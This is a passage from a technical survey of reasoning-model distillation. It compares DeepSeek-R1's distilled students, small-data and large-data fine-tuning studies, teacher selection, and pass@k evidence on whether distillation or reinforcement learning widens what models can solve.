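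The GPQA Diamond scores are less stable. Zhu and colleagues measured 40.3% for the smallest student, compared with DeepSeek's 33.8%, but their standard setup always put the correct answer first. Moving it to another position usually lowered the students' scores by more than five points, so DeepSeek's figure is probably more accurate.

Newer exams are a harder check because their questions cannot have leaked into the training data. In Zhu and colleagues' evaluation, the four Qwen students' scores fell to 23.7%, 40.0%, 52.0% and 56.6% on the 2025 AIME, which was held after DeepSeek released the models. In DeepSeek's own test, R1's score fell much less, to 75% on one of that year's two papers. The students may therefore be further behind R1 than the 2024 scores suggest, although R1's 2025 score is based on only fifteen questions.

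The 2025 exam also seems to have been unusually hard for AI models. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares AIME results going back to 1983 and finds that most models did substantially worse on the 2025 questions. It also finds that the 70-billion-parameter student's score on that exam ranged from 30% to 70% across runs, so a single run is unreliable.

Results from 2026 make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the students' ability. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* reports that the 7-billion-parameter student scored 43.1% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 37.9% on the 2025 exam. Its base model scored 0.2% on the 2026 exam.

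### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of the 32-billion-parameter student, for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 attempts per step, that is over five million attempts, about as many as in R1-Zero's training.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
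|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on all four tests, by more than 25 points on the AIME. Reinforcement learning still raised the base model to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on the AIME.

Results for other sizes suggest that the advantage of distillation depends on the base model. In the next table, all the figures for the two smallest models come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who also tested versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning without R1's traces. The table shows the best of these versions. The starting score for Qwen2.5-32B comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for that model. The other figures for the two larger models are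 DeepSeek's. The distilled version of DeepSeek-V3-Base is Dev3.

| Base model | AIME 2024 before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After SFT on DeepSeek's examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 16.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 30.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | near 0 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 78.1 |

The comparisons for the two smallest models are rough, because their reinforcement learning runs limited answers to a few thousand tokens. Still, distillation does far better than reinforcement learning on the smaller models, and the two methods tie only on the 671-billion-parameter model.

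A likely reason is that, under GRPO's advantage formula, a model learns from a question only if its sixteen attempts earn different rewards. If it succeeds 1% of the time, all sixteen attempts fail in 85% of cases, and most of the computation is wasted. At a success rate of 15.6%, DeepSeek-V3-Base's starting rate on the AIME, all sixteen fail only about 7% of the time. A weak model therefore spends much of its training on attempts that give it nothing to reinforce, while a distilled student gets successful traces from the start.

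So a 32-billion-parameter model can have the skill needed to score 72.6%, but DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on a model of that size did not produce it. Pass@k tests address the separate question of whether the base model could already solve those problems at least once in many attempts.

DeepSeek's failures with smaller models support the same conclusion. In early experiments with a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B did better, reaching 22.3% against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek picked that model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pre-training data could not have included a reasoning model's traces. Small models can evidently learn some reasoning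 without such traces.

Later work raised Qwen2.5-32B's score above 47.0% without using a teacher's traces. By March 2025, *DAPO* had reached 50% in half as many steps as the 47.0% run, while plain GRPO reached only 30% in the same project. In April, *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, reported 60.4% within 5,000 steps. In three months, better algorithms had cut the gap to the distilled student from about 26 points to 12.

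Some of that catching up may be specific to the 2024 AIME, which many groups used to measure their progress. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning often shrank on the 2025 exam. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 28.0% to 8.8%, while the score of the distilled model of the same size fell from 52.3% to 39.0%.

### What DeepSeek concluded

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes from the 32-billion-parameter comparison that distilling a stronger model gives excellent results, whereas reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match them. It adds that distillation is economical, but that surpassing what humans can do "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

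The first conclusion holds for a developer who already has the traces. The comparison counts all the compute used for exploration in the reinforcement learning run, but for the student it leaves out the exploration that produced Dev2. It therefore shows that copying a skill into a small model takes less compute than rediscovering it there, but shows little about the total compute needed to obtain the skill.

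The second conclusion is a forecast that DeepSeek's experiment did not test. It is plausible, since the distilled models were trained on reasoning traces that existed only because reinforcement learning had first worked on a much larger model. Only Dev3's result complicates the forecast, because Dev3 did slightly better than the model that generated its reasoning traces.

### The four questions

**Did any student outperform its teacher or the best model of its time?** With one attempt per question, no student outscored R1 on any of the five tests, so none advanced the capability frontier. Under majority voting, which counts each model's most common answer out of 64, the 70-billion-parameter student tied R1 at 86.7% on the AIME. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 83.3% that way, above R1's single-attempt score, but 64 attempts by a model of that size take about twelve times the computation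 of one R1 attempt of similar length.

The students did well against slightly older reasoning models. The 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini on every test except Codeforces. The 7-billion-parameter student, which anyone could download, scored 55.5% on the AIME, above the 44.6% that *ReTool* (2025) lists for o1-preview. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024, four months before the student's release.

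DeepSeek published scores for the distilled models only in mathematics, science questions and contest programming. It tested R1 on many more tasks, including recalling facts, working with long documents and fixing real software, so its results don't show how much of R1's wider ability the students have. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

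Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Training R1-Zero and R1 took another 142,000 hours, or $284,000, and pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base cost far more. Anyone estimating algorithmic progress has to decide how much of this cost to attribute to the distilled models.

Only the smaller students need much less computation than R1 to run. R1 uses just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs almost as much computation per token, and the 70-billion-parameter student needs nearly twice as much. The main advantage of these two students is that they take up far less memory than R1. The 14-billion-parameter student scores 69.7% on the AIME with less than 40% of R1's computation per token. The smallest student uses about 4%, but its score is less than half of R1's.

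**Could anyone have trained the distilled models without the teacher?** In January 2025, DeepSeek could not match the 32-billion-parameter student by reinforcement learning alone. The 60.4% in *VAPO* shows that much of the gain did not require a teacher, but not whether the remaining 12 points did. The case for needing a teacher is stronger for the two smallest Qwen students. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base models, and none reached 60% of the distilled student's AIME score.

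## Open experiments with a thousand and a million reasoning traces

All six of DeepSeek's students trained on the same 800,000 examples, so their scores don't show how many examples a student needs. That number helps in working out what distillation transfers. A thousand worked problems can't contain much mathematics, so if a model starts solving contest problems after training on that few, most of the ability was probably already in the base model and the teacher only brought it out. If scores are still rising at a million examples, the student may be learning something it lacked. University groups have trained models at both scales, mostly with data and models that anyone can download.

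### Passing o1-preview by copying

Two months before R1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) warned about easy gains. The project aimed to reproduce OpenAI's o1. In the first part, the team had built long traces by tree search, exploring many partial solutions and joining the explored paths, including dead ends, into one text. In the second part, they instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of traces distilled from o1-mini.

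The student solved 13 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The paper's subtitle, "Surpassing O1-preview", refers to this one-question lead. The result did not move the capability frontier. As *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out, the student had not passed its teacher, o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on this exam.

In the same subtitle, Huang and colleagues ask whether the result is big progress or a bitter lesson, and they mostly argue that it is a bitter lesson. They say a student model can never truly surpass its teacher, that groups relying on distillation will not build the search and reinforcement learning systems that produced o1, and that young researchers will learn to write prompts instead of working from first principles. The first claim is too strong, since DeepSeek's Dev3 later scored slightly higher than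 the model that had written its traces. The worry about infrastructure has held up better, because DeepSeek's student models depended on that kind of training system.

In a side experiment, they trained a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 of the mathematical traces, in English and in Chinese translation. Its accuracy on a set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. The longer reasoning introduced new errors, and some answers described search-engine lookups that never happened and included made-up results.

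### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, cut the training set to 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They removed faulty entries and then any question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already answer. They chose most of the 1,000 by repeatedly picking a field at random and drawing a question from it, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, took 26 minutes on 16 processors. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the traces reach the right answer.

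They also trained the same student on other selections from the pool.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The choice of examples seems to matter more than their number, though each result comes from a single run. Training on the full set took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for the chosen thousand. Neither figure includes the processor time used to generate the 59,000 traces from which the thousand were chosen.

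A technique called budget forcing raised the AIME score slightly further, to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end token and inserts "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes catches a mistake. The gain levelled off after about six interventions, and blocking the ending too often can send the model into loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the student to plenty of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the result reveals an ability latent in the pre-trained parameters. The examples cover 50 fields, so the student trained on only about twenty problems in each on average.

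Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *LIMO*. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH-500. They then fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pre-training data was weaker in mathematics and code, on the same examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. Since the model size and examples were the same, the difference must come mostly from what the two models had learned before fine-tuning.

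Finding those 817 examples also took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, removed any that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few tries, and kept only those that R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student often failed to solve. The solutions came from human experts and several models, including R1. The researchers then chose solutions with clear organisation, fuller explanation at the hard steps and frequent checking.

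Two smaller experiments, each with 500 problems, tested these choices. In one, training on the solutions the researchers had rated best gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the solutions to the same problems they had rated worst. In the other, replacing easy problems with past AIME questions, with R1 writing all the solutions, raised the AIME score by 16 points to 51.5%. Past AIME questions resemble the test, but the student trained on them also had the highest MATH-500 score of the three compared.

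*LIMO* concludes from these results that a few examples might activate any reasoning ability, however complex, in a model with enough background knowledge. Its tests are mostly mathematics exams, given to models pre-trained heavily on mathematics, so the evidence is far too narrow to support that claim.

### A million examples

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied how to build a much larger training set, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples. They changed one step at a time and kept the version with the best average score over eight tests in mathematics, programming and science.

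The source of the questions made the largest difference. The best programming source gave an average score 17 points higher than the worst. Mixing in more sources didn't help, and using the two best programming sources gave a score about five points higher than combining sixteen. Choosing hard questions, or questions that draw long answers from a language model, also worked better than choosing at random.

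Repeating questions did little if any harm to scores. In the science experiments, training on sixteen teacher answers to each question gave an average score of 36.2%, against 35.0% for one answer to each of sixteen times as many questions. At 31,600 examples, sixteen answers per question means only about 2,000 different questions. Filtering out doubtful answers brought no clear gain. For mathematics, filtering with a GPT model that verified answers gave a score of 40.0%, slightly below the 41.6% from discarding answers at random.

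The final set has 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics. The table covers four generations of the project's data. The first row shows the student model before training.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
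| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the recipe changed too, most visibly between the last two rows. But Guha and colleagues also varied the amount alone, from 316 to 31,600 examples, and scores rose with it under each recipe.

In a retest, OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by 15.3 points on the 2025 AIME and by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond lead is doubtful because DeepSeek's student scored 33.2% in the retest, while DeepSeek had published 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to under five points. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, below the 12.7% of the model it started from.

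### How both results can hold

The two lines of work used students of different sizes, but they share a dataset. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 17,000 public R1 traces used for Bespoke-Stratos-7B, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 15.0% to 14.3%. The two models scored almost the same before training, yet the traces helped the larger one a great deal and the smaller one not at all, at least on this test. A small number of examples is enough only when the student already has a lot of latent ability.

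At 32 billion parameters, scores also keep rising with more data, but more slowly. *s1* lists scores of 26.7% before training, 50.0% after a thousand examples, 63.3% for another group's model trained on 17,000, and 72.6% for DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000. The first thousand examples added about as many points as the next 799,000. The models had different teachers, so the comparison is rough, but it would explain why one group could call a thousand examples sufficient while another found that scores kept rising with more data.

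The *s1* results seem to conflict with this, because training on all 59,000 examples did hardly better than training on the chosen thousand. But with only 30 AIME questions, the confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so there could easily be a real gain of ten points.

The groups also agree that selection matters. The same 32-billion-parameter student scored 57.1% on the AIME when trained on LIMO's 817 examples and 50.2% when trained on an early OpenThoughts set of 114,000. The later OpenThoughts experiments also found that well-chosen questions matter a great deal. Muennighoff co-wrote both *s1* and *OpenThoughts*.

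The first thousand traces mostly teach a capable model to use what it already knows. The effect of the next million is less clear. The 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples include sixteen answers per question, so they cover only about 75,000 different questions and seem to provide practice in a method more than a wider range of material. That practice could make a student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, or it could enable the student to solve new ones. Li and colleagues found that one attempt by a fine-tuned student did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before training, which suggests that much of the gain comes from reliability.

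### The structure of a trace

If traces mainly activate ability the student already has, errors in them should do little harm as long as the traces still show how the reasoning proceeds. Li and colleagues' experiment with altered traces supports this, since wrong final answers lowered the student's score by only about three points.

Corrupting the arithmetic also did surprisingly little harm. The researchers replaced digits in the correct traces with random ones, producing lines like "1+1=3". The student averaged 64.2% with half the digits replaced and 62.0% with 70% replaced, compared with 66.3% after training on clean traces and 56.7% before training on any traces. Replacing every digit, however, cut the score to 2.7%. A plausible reason is that 4,618 examples of partly garbled arithmetic can't overwrite what the student learned in pre-training, while a set with no usable numbers teaches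 it to write numbers at random.

Changing the order and connection of steps did much more damage. A separate language model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning paused, backtracked or included a check. The researchers then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems.

| Change to the traces | A third of steps (%) | Two thirds (%) | All steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
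| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Replaced from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Student models trained on shuffled traces wrote long answers and often used words such as "wait", but over 92% of their answers began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. Student models trained on traces with replaced steps wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1.

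The experiments give good evidence that a student that already knows arithmetic can learn from a trace how to explore, check and turn back, even when many of the details are wrong. This may also be why filtering out doubtful answers helped so little in *OpenThoughts*. The paper's title goes a little too far in claiming that structure matters and content does not. Each replacement step came from a correct solution and made sense alone but had no bearing on the problem at hand, which is arguably a flaw in content. Traces with wrong final answers may also contain mostly sound steps.

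### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

Most groups in early 2025 used R1 as the teacher because it was the strongest open-weight reasoning model. Guha and colleagues compared it with QwQ-32B, Alibaba's much smaller reasoning model. R1 scored 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But a student trained on QwQ-32B's mathematical traces averaged 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 64.8% for one trained on R1's.

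*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eleven teachers and five students. Each teacher answered the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained each student separately on each teacher's answers, three times per pairing. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers.

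| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
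| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than Qwen3-235B-Thinking for all five students and better than R1 for four, though its lead over R1 was only 0.3 points for the largest student. The 4-billion-parameter teacher was the best for two students. Across all eleven teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its student's averaged only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order. The teacher's parameter count did not predict the student's score. Since small teachers are far cheaper to run, choosing the teacher that produces the best student can also cut the cost of the data.

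Belonging to the same model family as the student may help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking did poorly with Qwen students. Yang and colleagues argue that a useful trace has to differ from what the student would write, or there is nothing to learn, and still consist of steps the student finds plausible. They measure this with two numbers for each token. One is the text loss, −log S(y | c), which is high when the student gives the token little probability. The other is the token's rank among everything the student might have written next. They divide one total by the other over the whole trace, counting any rank above 100 as 100:

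rank–surprisal ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ −log S(y | c)

A lower ratio is better, and the measure penalises both tokens the student was going to write anyway and tokens it would be very unlikely to write. A token that the student gives a probability of 0.1 but ranks second adds 2 to the numerator and 2.3 to the denominator, a ratio of 0.87. The ratio is 9.5 for a token with a probability of 0.9, and 8.7 for one with a probability of 0.001 at rank 60.

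The ratio's rank correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86, but the test used only eleven teachers per student and covered only mathematics. The correlation fell to 0.70 when the cap on ranks was 50 instead of 100. The researchers also used the ratio to pick one trace for each problem from 33 candidates. Trained on those traces, Qwen3-14B averaged 78.6%, compared with 70.2% for random picks and 77.4% with its best single teacher.

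The size of the student also affects which traces it can use. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students on either long reasoning traces or short ordinary solutions to the same 7,500 problems. Every student of up to 3 billion parameters did better with the short solutions, and every student from 7 billion up did better with the long traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 34.2% with short solutions and 27.0% with long traces, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59.3% and 73.0%. The effect of a larger teacher was weaker than the abstract suggests, since only the three students below 2 billion parameters did better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one, and for one of them the difference was under a point.

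DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student gained a lot from long traces, which seems to contradict this. But it started from a mathematics model, and Li, Yue and colleagues found that such models had much less trouble with long traces than general models of the same size. DeepSeek's student was also trained on over a hundred times as many examples. The best training set Li, Yue and colleagues found for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter student had one long trace for every four short solutions. The student averaged 45.9% with this mixture, compared with 43.4% with short solutions alone.

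*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a student can follow a given solution. It gives the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and lets it try to finish four times from each point. On the same 1,000 solutions, a student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer in 71.0% of its attempts, one with 1.7 billion in 85.5%, and one with 4 billion in 91.9%. The smallest student's failures were concentrated in the solutions it found hard to continue, where it succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 94% on the rest. How easy a correct solution is to follow therefore depends on the student.

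The solutions in this test answer school mathematics problems in at most 1,024 tokens, so the result may not hold for traces ten times as long. The experiment also varies the student far more than the teacher, so it supports the idea that a trace has to suit the student but doesn't explain why QwQ-32B in particular is such a good teacher.

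## Whether distillation lets a model solve problems it never could

Pass@1 can't show whether a distilled student solves new problems or only solves the same ones more reliably. It can rise while the set of problems the student can solve shrinks.

### How a better score can hide a smaller range

Kim and colleagues give an example with two invented models and three questions. The first three rows show each model's chance of solving a question in one attempt.

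| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Question 3 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Pass@1 | 0.601 | 0.5 |
| Pass@256 | 0.845 | 1.0 |

With one attempt at each question, Model 1 is clearly better. With 256 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the first two questions, but Model 1's chance of solving the third is only 1 − 0.997²⁵⁶, or about 0.537, which brings its average score to about 0.85. Model 2 is already ahead at two attempts, with an average of 0.75 to Model 1's 0.66.

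*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that pass@k always moves in the same direction as pass@1 on any single question. Their averages over many questions can move in opposite directions only because the two measures weight questions differently. If the chance of success p on a question changes slightly, pass@k changes by about k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. For k = 256, that factor is about 119 when p is 0.003 and practically zero when p is 0.5. Changes in average pass@256 therefore come almost entirely from questions the model rarely solves.

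Whether Model 1 "can" solve the third question is partly a matter of convention. Kim and colleagues count a question as within a model's range if p is above a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%, so the answer for Model 1, at 0.3%, depends on the threshold chosen. With 2,000 attempts, Model 1 would almost certainly succeed.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. In mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B, the general Qwen2.5 base models at 7B, 14B and 32B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They set k as high as 128 on most tests and 1,024 on the AIME. Both models in each pair got the same prompts and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

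The RLVR models led at k = 1, but as k grew, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The base models also overtook the RLVR models in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

Longer training widened the gap. The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's scores on 821 competition problems, which Yue and colleagues kept out of training, changed during one reinforcement learning run.

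| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, another RLVR model solved one that its base model didn't and failed to solve four that its base model did.

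Yue and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled student with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with an RLVR-trained version of that base model. The student's pass@k stayed well above the base model's as k grew. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, while distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher. Their conclusion about distillation is based on a single student.

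The RLVR finding has held up in several replications. Kim and colleagues found that RLVR raised the accuracy of two small models on MATH-500 by 9 to 14 points but changed pass@256 by at most 0.2 points. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that most of the gain comes from models solving in one attempt what they could already solve within k attempts. There are exceptions, however. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the range of problems a model can solve may shrink early in training and widen if training continues long enough.

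Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all of the RLVR models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They found that the base model assigns the RLVR model's solutions about as much probability as its own likelier ones, but they checked this on only two problems. An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests otherwise. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%, while fine-tuning it on the RLVR version's correct answers raised its accuracy to 74.2%. The RLVR model's solutions evidently contained something useful that the base model's own correct solutions mostly lacked, even though the two models could solve about the same questions.

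### Lucky answers

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for any model with a nonzero chance of success, so at large k it reflects luck as well as ability. The AIME is especially vulnerable because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random from that range would have a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1,024 of about 64%.

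Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME questions that were easy to guess and read each model's solutions to the remaining ones it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six questions they could judge, and the RLVR model for four of six. This suggests that the base model's successes were not mostly luck, although a dozen questions is a small sample.

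Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a correct answer only if a language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this stricter measure, an RLVR version of Qwen2.5-32B kept its lead over the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The effect was much less clear on MATH-500, and the RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva.

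The judge is poor at detecting flawed reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges did no better at catching these errors. Something about the base model's solutions led the judge to reject many of them, but its rejections aren't good evidence that the reasoning was wrong.

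Token limits also affect scores. Taşaltı and colleagues found that letting models write longer answers could raise pass@64 by more than fifty points, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong. A distilled student writes much longer answers than its base model, so a limit of 16,384 tokens would hold the student back more. Lucky guesses would probably favour the base model, whose answers vary more. The student in Yue and colleagues' comparison stayed ahead despite both disadvantages, which makes the case for distillation somewhat stronger.

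### What the teacher adds

Kim and colleagues asked why distillation widened the student's range when RLVR did not. A teacher's traces contain ways of reasoning, such as checking a result or trying another approach, and they also contain mathematics that the student may not know. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues compared three models:

- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model.
- DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which started from that base model.
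- A "reasoning-only" student that they trained themselves from the same base model.

For the reasoning-only student, Kim and colleagues had the base model answer each of the 7,500 questions in the MATH training set 256 times and dropped every question it never got right. QwQ-32B then answered each remaining question eight times, and the student trained on up to four correct answers per question. They reasoned that since the base model could already solve all these questions, the traces could teach it new ways of reasoning but no new knowledge.

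The reasoning-only student was more accurate than the base model, scoring 68% against 60% on MATH-500. But on the 2025 AIME, the base model's pass@k caught up with the student's and then overtook it as k grew. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of the base model, with a pass@256 of 70.0% against 56.7%. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 left its score at 56.7%. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and got the same result for the reasoning-only student.

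They also tracked results on the MATH-500 questions that the base model rarely solved. The last two columns count the questions on which each student did clearly worse, meaning its number of correct answers fell below the range in the first column.

| Base model's correct answers out of 256 | Questions | DeepSeek's student | Reasoning-only student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 to 16 | 34 | 0 | 10 |

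Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation must introduce new knowledge to expand the range of problems a student model can solve. Otherwise, they argue, it works like RLVR, raising accuracy on easier questions while lowering it on the hardest.

### Does it have to be new knowledge?

The AIME result is based on 30 questions, so the base model's 56.7% means it solved 17, and the 70.0% for DeepSeek's student means it solved 21. Even if the student solved the same 17 and four more, all four differences would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. The MATH-500 results cover more questions and support the same conclusion, but chance affects them too. A model that solves a question once in 256 attempts has a 37% chance of never solving it in the next 256, so some of the reasoning-only student's losses would appear even if it hadn't changed.

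Several differences besides knowledge could also affect the two students' pass@256 scores. DeepSeek's student learned from R1's partly trained predecessor, and the reasoning-only student learned from QwQ-32B. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples, including programming and science, while the reasoning-only student trained on at most about 29,000, all on MATH questions. Kim and colleagues also sampled DeepSeek's student at a lower temperature, 0.6 instead of 0.9, which makes a model's answers less varied.

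The base model had solved 97.2% of the 7,500 training questions at least once in 256 attempts, so the filter meant to keep out new knowledge removed only about 210. The reasoning-only student therefore trained on nearly the whole set, and the experiment can't show that the excluded questions would have made the difference. A better test would train two students on equal numbers of traces from the same teacher, one on questions the base model can solve and the other on questions it can't.

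It's also unclear what "knowledge" means here. A trace might use a theorem the base model has never used, even on a question the base model can solve. DeepSeek's student may have gained its range through long practice in exploring and checking, while learning few new facts. Kim and colleagues classify the training data by whether a correct answer appears among the base model's samples, and by that standard any ability the base model lacks counts as knowledge. The claim that only new knowledge helps then comes close to saying that a student's range widens when it learns to do something it couldn't do before.

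Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skill more cleanly. They invented 25 operations on digits, each defined by a random table that a model can only memorise. Before distillation, the student knew 20 of the tables and could apply them in a chain, using each result in the next step. It almost always failed at branching calculations, where it had to hold on to one result while working out another. The teacher was a copy of the student that had also trained on branching calculations, using only those 20 tables.

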